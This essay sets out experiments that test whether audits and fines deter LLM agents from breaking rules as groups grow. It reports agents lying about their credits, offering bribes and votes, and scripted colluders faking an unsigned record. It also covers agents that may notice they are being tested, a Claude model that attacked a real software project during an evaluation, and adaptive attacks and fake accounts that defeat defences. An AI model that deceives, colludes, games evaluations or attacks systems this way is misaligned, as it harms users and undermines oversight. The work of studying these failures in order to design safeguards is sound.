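Payoff calculations show what agents have reason to do, but language models may behave differently. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in five games. One was Chicken, in which each player does best by daring while the other gives way, but both do badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions never did. All the models were fairly small, so the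 strongest current ones may be more consistent.

Behaviour can also depend on factors outside the payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Claude remained cooperative in a public goods game even when its prompt told it to be selfish, and that the language of the prompt changed which strategies models preferred. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested deposits that agents forfeit if they collude. The deposit needed to deter collusion varied between models and was higher when the models' outputs were more random.

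Small margins are risky if agents make mistakes. One standard model of imperfect choice, quantal response, assumes that agents choose better options more often but not always. If breaking a rule costs an agent L, the probability that it does so is

1/(1 + e^(L/T)),

where T measures how erratic its choices are. At T = 1, an agent in the audited group of five, which would lose 3, breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time. In the group of fifty with the same audit rate, it would lose only 0.30 and breaks the rule 43 per cent of the time. Exact calculation rates both groups as safe from individual breaches.

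Agents don't always act as the calculation predicts. Anchor, in the simulated town, kept committing crimes despite the penalties, while the trader in Bańka and Chudziak's experiment hardly ever got a bad trade approved, even when cheating would have paid. But an analyst should not rely on agents to overlook a profitable breach. Mammadli and colleagues point out that choosing a model amounts to choosing a strategy, and owners who keep whichever agent earns the most will tend to select agents that exploit a weakness in the mechanism.

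## Testing a mechanism in experiments with many agents

Agents do not always choose the action with the highest payoff, so a mechanism that should work according to the payoff calculation still needs to be tested with real agents. To learn whether it scales, experimenters have to increase the number of agents while keeping the rules the same. Experiments on the main platforms have mostly varied the models or the rules instead.

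### Existing testbeds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents have more than 120 tools, and they can commit crimes and vote on new laws. The researchers created five versions of the town that differed only in the language models behind the agents. Ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes and added 32 articles to the town's constitution, while all ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents were dead within four days.

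The researchers could use the logs to check what agents said against what they had done. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent with unspent credits told others that it had none. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but the researchers confirmed only two traded votes and no completed bribes across all five towns. An experiment on side payments therefore needs to count offers and payments separately.

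Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt Emergence World as a smaller simulated town because the original code is not public. The town's agents had 39 tools. Over 79 main runs, they varied rule enforcement and control of the record, but always used ten agents.

Concordia is a simulator in which a "game master" program decides what happens when agents act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used it, with five kinds of situation, including haggling and collective action by workers. Contestants wrote the software around a language model, and the organisers tested their agents in scenarios the contestants had not seen. Some agents negotiated moderately well, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

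*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies larger groups in a simulated market with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. In the larger market, when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. That experiment changed how many options each agent saw, not the number of agents.

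Another testbed, the Arena, is part of *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It is due to open in early 2027, and agents there will run small businesses, make payments and sell real products. In preparation, ARIA funded a project in which two agents negotiated contracts and enforced them automatically. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro names groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents as the next step.

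A few experiments have varied group size under fixed rules. Ye and Steinhardt increased it from 16 to 64 agents in a study of false reports, and Del Giudice and colleagues increased it from 9 to 25 in a study of group labels. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reached hundreds by having each model write its strategy once, as a program, instead of making a new decision every round. None of these experiments tested whether audits and fines deter less as the group grows.

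### A design that varies group size

An experiment that tests this directly could cross four factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2, 5, 20 or 100 |
| Audits per round | Half of the agents (fixed rate) or one agent (fixed budget) |
| Scripted colluders | None, 10 per cent or 30 per cent |
| Record | Central or shared |

The factors form 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 conditions. With 20 runs of each, the experiment has 960 runs.

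An experiment that compares group sizes should keep the gain from breaking the rule the same in each. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, an agent that keeps its 10 units gains 2.5 in a pair but 9.85 in a group of 100, so the larger group might comply less only because each agent has more to gain. In a game that avoids this problem, each agent earns 10 per round, and breaking the rule earns it 4 more but takes 8 from the other agents, in equal shares. Each agent then earns 10 if all comply and 6 if none do, whatever the size of the group.

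An agent pays a fine of 30 if an audit finds a breach. Each round has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so a run lasts 20 rounds on average. The experimenters can draw 20 run lengths in advance and use the same ones in every condition.

Small groups cannot contain exactly 10 or 30 per cent colluders, so the experimenters round up. The table shows the resulting numbers, and the expected fine for a breach when the record is honest:

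| Agents | Colluders at 10% | Colluders at 30% | Expected fine, fixed rate | Expected fine, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 0.3 |

An agent gains 4 from a breach, so with a fixed rate, complying is the better choice in every group. With a fixed budget, it is the better choice in groups of two and five but not in groups of 20 or 100.

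Because the number of colluders is rounded to a whole number, one colluder makes up half of a pair but only a fifth of a group of five. The experimenters should therefore compare the groups of 20 and 100 to study the effect of group size at a constant share of colluders. In a pair, the two audit levels are identical, and so are the 10 and 30 per cent shares of colluders. Eight of the 48 conditions are therefore duplicates, which provide extra runs for the two-party case.

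The colluders break the rule in every round and lie to protect one another. In the central condition, one agent's software keeps the only record, which is unsigned. If the group contains colluders, one of them runs that software, hides its partners' breaches, and reports a breach whenever an honest agent is audited. Honest agents therefore pay the same fine whether or not they comply, so the fine no longer gives them a reason to comply.

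In the shared condition, every agent's software keeps a copy of the record, and an agent is fined only if more than half of the other agents' copies show a breach. In a pair, the only other copy may belong to a colluder, who can then get an honest partner fined. In the larger groups, colluders never hold more than half of the other copies, so false accusations fail. The mechanism should therefore prevent false fines better in a group of 20 than in a pair.

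*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) used a similar design on a smaller scale, crossing the visibility of agents' behaviour with the share of "anchoring" agents, which were meant to stabilise cooperation. Over ten rounds, public visibility slowed the decline in cooperation about as much as having anchoring agents make up 10 per cent of the group. When they made up 20 per cent, cooperation rose.

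### Outcomes and criteria

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Breaches | Share of decisions in which an unscripted agent breaks the rule |
| Detection | Share of all breaches that lead to a fine |
| Innocent agents sanctioned | Share of compliant decisions that lead to a fine |
| Group earnings | Average per agent per round, after fines |
| Cost of monitoring | Number of audits and of stored copies of entries |

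The first measure excludes the scripted agents because their breaches are not evidence about deterrence. The detection rate is mainly a check on the software, since it should match the audit rate if the record is honest.

Earnings matter because a mechanism could prevent every breach by stopping agents from dealing with one another. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) proposes to score agents in the Arena on both usefulness and security, because an agent that never interacts leaks nothing but is useless.

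Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. Each agent earns 4 more per round when all agents comply than when all breach, so if half of the agents are audited, an audit must cost less than 8 to be worthwhile. In a group of 100, the shared record also stores 10,000 copies of entries per round, while the central record stores 100.

The experimenters should state in advance what would count as success. They could say that a mechanism scales if, in runs without colluders, three things hold:

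- The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in the breach rate, from two agents to 100, lies entirely below 10 percentage points.
- Fewer than 1 per cent of compliant decisions lead to a fine.
- Groups of 100 earn more, after fines and monitoring costs, than groups of 100 without audits.

The mechanism fails to scale if the whole interval lies above 10 points, or if either of the other two conditions clearly fails. Any other result is inconclusive. Given the payoffs, the fixed rate should scale and the fixed budget should fail. Applying the same criteria to runs with colluders then tests whether the mechanism also withstands an attack.

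The comparison with unaudited groups needs 80 more runs, 20 for each group size. These runs also show whether agents break the rule when nobody checks. If they rarely do, the experimenters need a stronger temptation before the main experiment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues faced this problem and decided before their pilot runs to use the smallest reward for crime that produced at least ten crimes per simulated day.

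The 960 main runs require about 525,000 decisions by language models, 79 per cent of them in the groups of 100. If each model instead wrote its strategy as a program once per run, as in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, about 26,000 requests would be enough. Experimenters could also read the programs in advance, but the agents could respond to events only in ways their programs allowed.

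### How many runs are enough

A run with 100 agents does not provide 100 independent observations, because the agents react to one another and to the same events. If ρ is the correlation between the behaviour of two agents in the same run, N agents are worth about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred agents are worth 9.2, and even a million are worth only 10. Adding runs is therefore more useful than adding agents, and the analysis should treat the run as the unit of observation.

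The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between runs. Let d be the difference between two conditions' averages, divided by the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each condition (or "arm") needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ **16/d²** runs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For d = 0.5, the rule gives 64 runs per arm. The next table uses the same rule to find the smallest effect that different comparisons could reliably detect.

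| Comparison | Runs per arm | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions in the simulated town | 5 | 1.79 |
| Any two of the 48 conditions | 20 | 0.89 |
| Fixed rate or fixed budget, 100 agents, no colluders | 40 | 0.63 |
| Fixed rate or fixed budget, 100 agents, all conditions | 120 | 0.37 |
| Central or shared record, all conditions | 480 | 0.18 |

The lower rows combine conditions, which gives a useful average only if the effect is similar in all of them. For instance, if a fine works under an honest keeper but not under a dishonest one, its average effect isn't meaningful. With five outcomes and 48 conditions, some differences will also look significant by chance, so the experimenters should name one main comparison in advance, such as the third row of the table.

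The same variation affects the criterion for scaling. Without colluders, there are 40 runs with 100 agents at a fixed rate and 80 runs with two agents across the whole design. If the standard deviation of breach rates between runs is 10 percentage points, the confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the interval extends about 8 points either side, and the result may well be inconclusive.

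In Study 3 of the simulated town, crime varied widely between runs with signed proof. The five runs had 5, 27, 14, 29 and 43 crimes, a standard deviation of about 15. They averaged 23.6 crimes, compared with 30.8 in the runs with uncertain proof. If that is the true difference and both conditions vary equally, detecting it reliably would take about 66 runs per condition.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues predicted that signed proof would lead to fewer crimes in at least three of five matched pairs of runs. They observed this in four pairs, but did no significance tests. If proof made no difference, a result of three or more would happen half the time, and four or more about 19 per cent of the time.

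### Certain proof and the promise of it

In Studies 2 and 3 of the simulated town, only the agents with signed proof had prompts saying that proof was certain, so either the proof or the prompt could have reduced crime. Testing two more conditions would separate these explanations. The table shows the average number of crimes per run in Study 3 and what each explanation predicts for the two missing conditions.

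| | Prompt says "may be proven" | Prompt says "is always proven" |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain proof** | 30.8 (observed) | 30.8 if only proof matters; 23.6 if only the prompt matters |
| **Certain proof** | 23.6 if only proof matters; 30.8 if only the prompt matters | 23.6 (observed) |

The effect of proof is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the prompt is the average difference between the columns. Every run contributes to both estimates, so if only proof or only the prompt matters, 33 runs in each of the four conditions would give the required 66 per arm. If each accounts for half of the difference, the experiment needs about four times as many runs.

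The two may also interact. Agents might ignore the promise of certain proof until they have seen a few reports succeed. Detecting an interaction as large as the whole difference of 7.2 crimes requires about 132 runs per condition.

In the top right condition, the prompt is false, and agents can discover this when a genuine report fails. The experimenters should therefore also compare behaviour before the first failed report, to measure the promise's effect while agents have no evidence against it.

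### Dominant agents and recognisable tests

A few agents can determine a group's result. In the Emergence World town with mixed models, two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but so did Anchor, which committed only three. In the rebuilt town, Anchor had essentially the same profile but ran on Grok, and it committed most of the crimes. Neither the profile nor the model alone seems to explain which agents break the most rules.

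An experiment can reduce this problem by randomly assigning profiles and models to agents in each run, so that no profile always appears with the same model. The share of agents that break the rule at least once is also a useful measure, because a single persistent offender barely affects it. If the group's total violations fall while this share stays the same, the mechanism may have restrained one offender without deterring the rest.

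Agents may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents acted on the belief that a grader existed, though it probably did not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of another incident, in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The original model began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and newer models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may have recognised the replay as a test more often.

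Experimenters can test whether knowing about the test changes how often agents break rules by telling the agents in some runs that they are in a simulation. If those agents break fewer rules, the knowledge has an effect, and the results from the other runs may depend on how many agents guessed they were in a simulation. Presenting the same payoffs as a market, a shared server or a delivery network would show whether the result depends on a familiar scenario. It is safest to ask agents about their suspicions after the run, because asking earlier could make them suspicious.

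The measurements need checking too. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for deception. It flagged 28 cases in the mixed town, but the researchers confirmed only 12. Some of the false alarms were true statements about thefts and arson. If the experiment used such a classifier to measure breaches, a change in how often agents truthfully report crimes could look like a change in how often they lie.

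### Adversaries that adapt

Scripted colluders make conditions comparable because they do the same thing in every run. But a mechanism that defeats a fixed script may fail against an opponent that studies the mechanism. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, found new attacks on 12 defences against manipulation of language models. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found almost no successful attacks.

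A second stage could therefore replace the scripts with language models that know the rules, have a private channel and try to maximise their joint earnings. In a third stage, a team of people and agents could read the results of earlier runs and revise its attack. ARIA plans to include such red teams in the Arena and reward them for demonstrating weaknesses.

The result depends partly on the number of attempts. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time will probably fail in a single trial, but it has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 trials. The experimenters should fix the number of attempts in advance and report how often the best attack works in new runs.

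An adaptive opponent may also change something the script holds fixed, such as the number of accounts. In the group of 100 with 30 colluders, a false accusation fails because the colluders hold only 30 of the other 99 copies. If they could register 40 new accounts, they would hold 70 of 139, a majority, and could get any honest agent fined. ARIA expects a similar threat to the Arena itself, the use of multiple identities to manipulate its rankings.

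### Mixed models and owners

A group of agents that all run on the same model may behave differently from a group that mixes models. In Emergence World, violations made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero in the all-Claude town to 0.04 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to the influence of the other agents. But they report only one representative run of each town, and the mixed town had only two or three agents per model.

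Smith and colleagues' contest offers a more systematic way to study such influence. Each contestant's agent was in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. The majority scenarios test whether a cooperative group can resist a few uncooperative newcomers, while the minority scenarios test whether an agent can adapt to the customs of others. An experiment on audits could likewise place a few agents running an untested model among compliant ones, then reverse the proportions.

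Experiments should vary the number of owners separately from the number of models. A hundred agents could belong to 100 owners or to five owners with 20 agents each, and in either case they could run on one model or several. If breaches depend mostly on the number of owners, the group needs to know who controls each agent, but this knowledge will not help much if breaches depend mostly on the number of models.

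The mix of models may also change over time as owners copy successful agents. Tewolde simulated this by making higher-earning models more common. The cooperation score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when the same players met repeatedly, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any mechanism. A short test with a fixed mix could therefore underestimate cooperation under a good mechanism and overestimate it under a poor one.

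### What a simulation can show

Language-model agents are poor stand-ins for people in some respects. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared the two in repeated social dilemmas and found that groups of agents can behave like groups of people even when the individual agents don't behave like individual people. This matters less when the simulation uses the same kind of agent that people will deploy, but the deployed agents will have different instructions, tools and stakes.

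How often agents break rules in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how often they will in use. In the rebuilt town, the researchers adjusted the rewards until there was enough crime to study. Differences between conditions are more informative, particularly if they hold across several models and stories. A simulation can also reveal a weakness in the real system, such as a record keeper that can delete entries unnoticed.

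Results from small groups may not predict those from large ones, even with the same model. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed a given majority less strongly as their group grew. An analyst who measured conformity in groups of five and assumed it was the same in groups of 100 would overestimate how readily rule-breaking spreads in the larger groups. The experiment therefore needs to include the larger groups, despite their cost.

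### Field trials

The three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish suggest an order for trials outside the laboratory. A single organisation can try the mechanism first, since it controls all the agents and can undo their mistakes. At first, the software would only record which agents it would have fined. Real fines could follow, with small deposits and reversible transactions. Several organisations could then use the mechanism under agreed rules, before anyone relies on it among strangers.

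Nobody knows the true number of breaches in a real market, so the organisers have to plant some. Suppose they arrange 60 harmless breaches without telling the auditors, and the auditors find 45. The estimated detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 86 per cent. The planted breaches should resemble those a clever offender would choose, or the estimate will be too high. The organisers also need to look for false alarms. If 300 audits of compliant agents produce no wrongful fines, the true rate of wrongful fines could still be as high as 1 per cent.

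Complaints from users cannot replace these checks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals in a week. Employees whose agents ran on weaker models got worse deals and did not notice.

To measure deterrence, the organisers could introduce audits in some markets before others, in random order, and compare the number of breaches in markets with and without audits. As in the simulation, the agents within a market influence one another, so a trial in six markets provides only six independent observations, however many agents trade there. Six markets would be enough to reveal a serious fault in the mechanism, but too few to detect a moderate change in the number of breaches.
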